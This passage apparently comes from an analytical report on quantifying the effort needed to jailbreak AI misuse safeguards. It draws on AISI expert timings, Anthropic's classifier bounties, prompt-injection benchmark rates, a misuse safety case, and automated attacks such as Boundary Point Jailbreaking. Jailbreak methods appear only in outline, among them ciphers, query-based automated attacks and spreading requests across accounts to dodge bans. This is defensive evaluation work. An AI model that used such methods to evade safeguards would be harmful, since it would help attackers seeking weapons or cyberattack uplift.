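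The stronger the safeguard, the more requests testers need to collect these breaches. If the old version fails on 40% of requests within the budget, halving the hazard lowers this to 22.5%, and testers need about 105 requests on each version to get 65 breaches in total. If the old version fails on only 2%, they need about 2,200 on each.

### A fortyfold rise in expert effort

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading developers' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and over 7 hours on the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI describes one jailbreak for each model, and the two worked about equally well.

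The 10 minutes covers finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but not the original work of discovering it. On the newer model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The ratio therefore applies to an attacker who can look up other people's discoveries, and it may be a poor measure of how much harder the newer model is to attack from scratch.

AISI doesn't name the models or say whether they came from the same developer, so the gap may not be between two versions of one safeguard. Davies, who presented the same result in a talk, gave two other comparisons that differ almost as much:

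| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

If the two models in the top row had different developers, some of the fortyfold difference could have existed before those six months. The domain also matters, because biological misuse is among the most heavily defended. AISI saw much less progress in other domains and for models whose weights anyone can download and alter.

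AISI and Davies both attribute the improvement to developers' spending on safeguards, not to more capable models. In the 2025 agent red-teaming competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Testers therefore can't assume that a newer, more capable model is harder to breach.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and with one breach per model it is rougher than the ratio suggests. Suppose that the time to a breach is exponentially distributed, as it is when the hazard is constant. If two models are equally hard to breach, the chance that one particular model takes at least x times as long as the other is

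1 ÷ (1 + x)

At x = 39 this probability is 2.5%, and the chance of an equally extreme ratio in the opposite direction is also 2.5%. A 95% confidence interval for the true ratio therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 40, the interval is about 1 to 1,600.

The data barely rule out that the two safeguards are equally strong. With five breaches of each model and the same observed ratio, the interval would run from about 11 to 149, and with ten it would run from about 16 to 99. One time per model isn't enough to tell whether actual times vary less than an exponential distribution implies, as they might if every attack needs some hours of preparation, or more, as they might if experts differ widely in skill. The expert's need for a new attack is better evidence of improvement, because it suggests that the known attacks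 had stopped working.

The result comes from only two models, too few to establish a yearly rate, but readers can easily mistake it for a trend. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) describes it as a fortyfold rise over two years, or about sixfold a year. The same rise over six months would be 1,600-fold a year if it continued.

As of late October 2026, AISI does not appear to have published a newer comparison of expert times. In February, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools could reduce the hours an expert needs but increase computing costs, so later comparisons will have to report both.

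### Two studies of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers involved far more work. For the January 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active and multiplying by the length of a block. They adjusted the totals using hours participants reported in a survey. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though they note that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

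None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained such answers to more than six questions. Over 30 reports had one for the easiest question and four had one for the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The "last-generation" system uses the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The exchange classifier classifies each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier, and the production system does the initial screening with a low-compute probe of the guarded model's internal activity.

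Participants received eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries. The last column below adds 95% intervals, calculated as if the discoveries were independent events.

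| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

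Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. The rates support this, but if the production system were no better than the last-generation system, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the last-generation rate. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Together, the four campaigns found 21 vulnerabilities, about a third of the 65 needed to reliably detect a halving of the hazard.

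The tests also changed. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably helped attackers, so the rates may understate the improvement. But participants no longer had to spend credits on queries. If this made them less careful with queries, the number of vulnerabilities per query would fall even if the safeguard hadn't changed.

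The query count depends partly on the safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues included only people whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude those using the programme for other purposes. If a classifier missed more attacks, more attackers could therefore be left out of the count.

The reported discovery times are even harder to compare. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, counting only the successful attack, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system in total. Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but the shortest of 13 times will usually be much lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally strong. If the times are exponentially distributed, the shortest of 13 averages one thirteenth of the mean. The researchers accept that such measures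 depend on the amount of red teaming, so they prefer the rate per query.

The 2025 study and the production system can be compared only by hours of effort. The 2025 study produced nine reports in 4,720 hours, or about 1.9 per thousand hours, and testing of the production system found one vulnerability in 1,736 hours, or about 0.6 per thousand. The thresholds were similar, at seven of ten questions and six of eight. But the 95% interval for the production system runs from 0.01 to 3.2 per thousand hours, which includes the 2025 study's rate. The questions, prizes and guarded models also differed, and several of the nine reports may describe the same attack. The two studies therefore can't show that the newer classifiers take more effort to breach.

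The production system refused 0.05% of real traffic, so it disrupted ordinary users far less than the 2025 system, whose refusal rate of 44% made it unusable. Those frequent refusals may account for much of the 2025 system's resistance to attack. When Anthropic implemented the same design with a refusal rate of 0.073%, participants found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

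The results also depended on who did the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Prompt injection in successive system cards

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts came from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Rates for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%, according to The Decoder. Such figures for successive models would allow a nearly fair comparison of versions.

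Anthropic has since changed the test. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the card for Claude Opus 5 uses a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, because recent Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. It gives results at one and fifteen attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

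Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same benchmark, so their results can be compared. Attack success within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, which means the average hazard per attempt fell by about 64% (1 − ln(0.980) ÷ ln(0.945)). Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts came from different attacks and scenarios, so the gap between it and Opus 5's 2.0% is not a valid measure of improvement.

That estimate is less precise than it looks. Two percent of 28 scenarios is about half a scenario, so the rate must be either an average of estimated probabilities or a percentage of something more numerous than scenarios. Either way, a few weak scenarios could account for most of the difference. The attacks are also fixed in advance, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

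Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In the same month, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the new benchmark.

The cards also report attacks in particular settings, where comparing versions can be very misleading. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed, even without extra safeguards. It also reports that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. This difference doesn't establish that the newer model is weaker, because the attacker may have improved or the tasks may have changed. To compare the models,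 testers would have to run the later attacker on Opus 4.6.

Comparisons within one card are more reliable when only the safeguards change. In the same coding test, extra safeguards cut the success rate on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, they cut the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This is equivalent to cutting the average hazard by about 45%, but an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed more often than not.

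The opposite problem arises when a new version has no breaches. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% upper limit on the share that the same attacks could breach would be 2.3%. Once two successive versions score zero, testers can't tell which is stronger without a larger budget or better attacks.

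## From an effort curve to an estimate of risk in use

An effort-to-breach curve shows how hard a safeguard is to breach. How many people will breach it in use also depends on how many try and how long each of them keeps trying. If F(h) is the probability of a breach within h hours, then

expected number of successful attackers = sum of F(hᵢ) over all attackers

where hᵢ is the number of hours that attacker i is willing to spend. Red teams measure F. The hours have to come from somewhere else.

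### A thousand attackers

As an invented example, suppose a breach takes 100 hours on average and breach times are exponentially distributed, so F(h) = 1 − exp(−h ÷ 100). A thousand people attack the safeguard separately. Most give up after an hour, but a few continue for 100 hours. The last two columns show the effect of the developer making the safeguard ten times stronger.

| Attackers | Hours each | Chance of a breach (mean 100 hours) | Expected successes | Chance of a breach (mean 1,000 hours) | Expected successes |
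|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 1.0% | 8.96 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5% | 8.56 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 63.2% | 6.32 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| **1,000** | | | **23.84** | | **2.75** |

About 24 attackers breach the original safeguard and about three breach the stronger one. Even so, the chance that at least one person breaches the stronger safeguard is 94%. The attackers spend 2,800 hours between them, and the chance that they all fail is exp(−2,800 ÷ 1,000), or 6%. Getting the chance of any breach below 5% would take a mean time to breach of about 55,000 hours.

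For fraud, where the damage grows with the number of criminals, going from 24 successes to three is a large improvement. For a weapon that one person could use to kill thousands, 94% looks like failure, but a breach is only one step towards such an attack. If one in a hundred successful attackers went on to cause the harm, the chance of at least one doing so would fall from about 21% to under 3%.

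The result also depends on the shape of the curve. The one-hour attackers account for nine of the 24 successes because an exponential curve gives each of them a 1% chance of success. If every breach took at least two hours, these attackers would account for none.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out how a developer could make this kind of calculation for an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs, released in May 2025, concerns a hypothetical developer and a novice attacker, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means that this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The developer has to show that the assistant adds less expected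 harm than some chosen limit. The argument goes as follows:

1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that the attacker would need answered.
2. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the safeguarded assistant. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. The result is one curve per tester, showing requests answered against time spent.
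3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost, combines the curves and extends them to longer times.
4. An "uplift model" turns the extra time into a change in the number of attempts that succeed.

The fourth step treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose that an attacker makes Q requests a day when nothing blocks them, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

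p_safeguarded(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r ÷ Q)

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then. The expected harm per year is

a × D × average of p(T)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success and T is the time that an attacker is willing to spend. The assistant's uplift is this harm minus the harm expected with no assistant. (The paper's printed equation for the second quantity uses the unsafeguarded curve, evidently by mistake.)

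In a hypothetical example, 30 people a year attempt an attack. Each has a 10% chance of success if they finish the necessary work and no chance if they stop earlier.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 1.20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 | 15% | 0.45 |

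The assistant adds 1.05 successes a year without safeguards and 0.30 with them. Doubling the number of attempts or the damage from each would double the added harm in both cases, but the safeguards would still remove about 71% of it. The percentage reduction is therefore more robust than the absolute figures, although it still depends on how long attackers persist.

### Bans, patches and a month to respond

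Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from account bans separately, because actually banning red-teamers during the main test would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account. To use invented figures, if a tester needs 12 hours and would have lost three accounts, and each replacement takes 20 hours, the score is 72 hours.

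Counting a ban as a delay avoids having to choose between treating it as an interruption and treating it as a defeat. This suits attackers who can always get another account, but it overstates the risk from those who can't, because a ban ends their attempt. The second red team can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much time stolen or forged identities would save.

The test also needs to be adjusted to account for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker might use only three answers a day, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the next patch. The developer therefore also patches during the test whenever a tester has had three requests answered. If jailbreaks are too rare to show how well patching works, the developer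 can make variations of one and give them to several testers.

After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared and made the safeguards useless. Attackers already partway through an attempt then progressed as fast as they would have without safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the limit.

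Both figures are illustrative. The researchers call the month arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the example's settings, especially how long an attack takes and how far below the limit the risk starts. A jailbreak that let someone cause the harm within days would leave no time to respond, and the researchers leave such threats an open question.

### What the experts have to supply

Red-teaming supplies E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities inform the estimates of Q and of success without safeguards. Experts judge the rest: how many people make an attempt, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed unaided, how much damage they do, and whether the list of requests represents what they would ask. Experts also judge whether the model's assumptions are conservative, including the assumptions that attempts are independent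 and that an assistant affects the risk only by saving time. The researchers describe some of their assumptions as false and the whole as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

More red-teaming can't reduce the uncertainty in the experts' estimates of the number of attempts and the damage. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the expected harm could be off by a factor of nine, however precisely testers had measured the curve.

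The calculation also covers only one way of causing harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the same problem with models of cyberattacks. The researchers often had to narrow a scenario to make their estimates more accurate, so they could not say how much AI changes the total risk. Covering more of the total as accurately would take many more models.

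Data on real attackers could replace some of this judgement, but published data contain little information about effort. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) drew on 2.2 million chatbot conversations, some from hacking events. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats by measures such as vocabulary and predictability. The researchers infer that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become.

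The evidence for that is weak. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the assistant's messages as toxic. That measure includes exchanges of insults and misses a polite request for a weapon design. A simple prompt may also have taken someone weeks to find. Developers could learn more from their own logs by recording how long each account continues after its first blocked request, though an attacker with ten accounts would look like ten people who gave up early.

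### Attackers who share

The calculation for a thousand attackers assumes that each starts from nothing. Suppose instead that the first to succeed publishes a universal jailbreak, that everyone who arrives later uses it, and that the developer never fixes it. If the attackers and their hours are spread evenly over a year, the expected share who arrive after the first breach is

1 − (1 − exp(−H ÷ m)) ÷ (H ÷ m)

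where H is the total of 2,800 hours and m is the mean time to a breach. With a mean of 100 hours, about 960 of the thousand attackers get a working jailbreak, compared with 24 when nobody shares. With a mean of 1,000 hours, about 665 do, compared with three. Making the safeguard ten times stronger now prevents less than a third of the successes, because its main effect is to postpone the first one.

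The speed of patching then matters more than the strength of the safeguard. A published jailbreak that works for a month would help about 83 of the thousand attackers, while one that works for a day would help about three.

In practice, sharing falls between these extremes. Timm and colleagues collected many of their attack components from forums, chat servers and social media, where people pass on and improve jailbreaks. They adapted most of these components because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying idea often still works in a new form. A later attacker may therefore have to do some work, but far less than the person who had the idea.

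Clymer and colleagues account for jailbreak sharing by letting the red team use any jailbreak that a novice could find or buy, so the measured effort drops when one becomes public. Their hypothetical developer also offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. The red team and the developer could still miss a jailbreak that circulates in a private group.

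Attackers can also switch models. Timm and colleagues warn that someone blocked by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another that will help. If several assistants are equally capable, an attacker needs only enough effort to breach the easiest one. A developer's estimate of its own assistant's uplift can then look reassuringly small, because a poorly guarded rival has already raised the baseline risk used for comparison.

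### Expert hours turned into computation

Automation can lower the cost of a breach without any change to the safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful jailbreak. The institute's automated attack then produced a universal jailbreak for about $330, using 660,000 queries. A similar run against the filter that screens prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries.

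Those prices exclude most of the effort. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute withheld its code and some details because anyone with the finished tool would pay little more than the cost of running it.

The attack on OpenAI's filter also ran on accounts exempt from bans. Suppose a developer banned each account after 100 queries and each new account cost $5 (invented figures). The 660,000 queries would then require 6,600 accounts, adding $33,000 to the $330. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a filter that judges each interaction separately may not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against this attack.

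A curve measured in expert hours can therefore go out of date in a few months. After that, testers who want to use the curve have to repeat the test with the best tools then available.

### Testers and the people they stand in for

Clymer and colleagues want testers who are at least as skilled and as eager to succeed as a novice. They would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and replace those who do much worse than the others. Testers could not own shares in the developer, because owning shares would give them a reason not to find anything. Testers could also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

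These choices should make the estimated effort too low for a typical novice. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert spent on the better-defended of two models. But the most skilled of many real attackers may still be better than any tester, and a single attacker could publish a jailbreak for others to use.

An attacker's ability also depends on the AI tools they have. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker got up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the result from the best of four attack methods. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

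More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Success fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. For a typical target, the relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). If attacker and target have equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Against a target that scores 85%, an attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 4% of requests and one that scores 80% on about 20%. The release of a better open model could thus raise the risk from an assistant that hasn't changed, which is why Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems after such a release.

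The study also forecasts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. This is much less certain, because the study tested no people. It used an assumed test score of 89.8% to represent a human, and people learn from one attack to the next in ways that the four automated methods don't reproduce. Four early Llama models were also far more resistant to attack than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training.

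In the 2025 agent competition, by contrast, the attackers were people, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance. AISI suggests that greater capability can even help an attacker, who may be able to talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The two results are compatible if capability matters when safeguards are similar, and developers' spending on safeguards matters more when safeguards differ.

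### What a jailbroken model can still do

A breach's value to an attacker depends on how good the model's answers are. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or bury it in other instructions, which can make the model worse at the task. Nikolić and others found that this loss, the "jailbreak tax," ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% of a model's performance. If a large loss were typical, risk estimates could count a breach as only a fraction of full access.

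*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a study from Anthropic, found much smaller losses in strong models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on harmless biology questions from five benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

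This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models were better at decoding. The institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, so a jailbreak that gets past strong filters does not necessarily make the answers less accurate.

If the value of a breach is proportional to the accuracy that remains, a breach that leaves 92.3% is worth about nine times as much as one that leaves 10%. A risk estimate that assumed a 90% loss would therefore be far too low for a model like Opus 4.6. Clymer and colleagues' method avoids this error because it scores the answers testers obtain and assumes no loss in the simulated collapse of the safeguards.

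The finding may not extend to every task. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues tested only one developer's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. They advise against assuming any loss unless someone has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

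### Decisions that need only a rough threshold

Clymer and colleagues answer doubts about their numbers by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. Some decisions also need much less than a full estimate of risk.

One such decision is whether to release a model. In the invented example with 30 attempts a year, the assistant saves an attacker 90 days of work. If evading the safeguards took more than 90 days, the attacker would do better without the assistant, and the developer would not need to know how many attackers there are or how much damage they would do. The developer has to show that evasion would take more than 90 days even with the fastest method an attacker could obtain, including published jailbreaks and automated tools. An average over testers who each started from scratch would not be enough to show this.

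A threshold can also be useful even if it only identifies weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which no well-known or easily found jailbreak should reliably produce help with weapons or cyberattacks. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, but failing is good evidence that its safeguards are behind those of other developers, who already use defences that would have passed.

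For monitoring, the useful threshold is the number of blocked requests that usually come before a breach. As an invented example, suppose 95% of a red team's breaches came after at least 30 blocked requests. A developer that suspended accounts after 10 blocked requests would interrupt nearly all of those attacks. The developer would need to show that attackers can't spread their requests over many accounts, and that the rule wouldn't suspend many harmless users.

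To account for patching, the developer has to compare how long a jailbreak stays usable with how long attackers need it. A jailbreak stays usable at least until the developer notices it, and the developer could measure that delay by having a red team secretly use one. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before release.

A rough threshold is of little use when even one breach would be unacceptable. To meet that standard with the thousand attackers, the mean effort needed for a breach had to be about 55,000 hours. Red-teamers would have to spend about 164,000 hours without a breach to show this with 95% confidence. A developer would therefore have to reduce the risk in other ways, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or giving access only to users whose identity and work it has checked.
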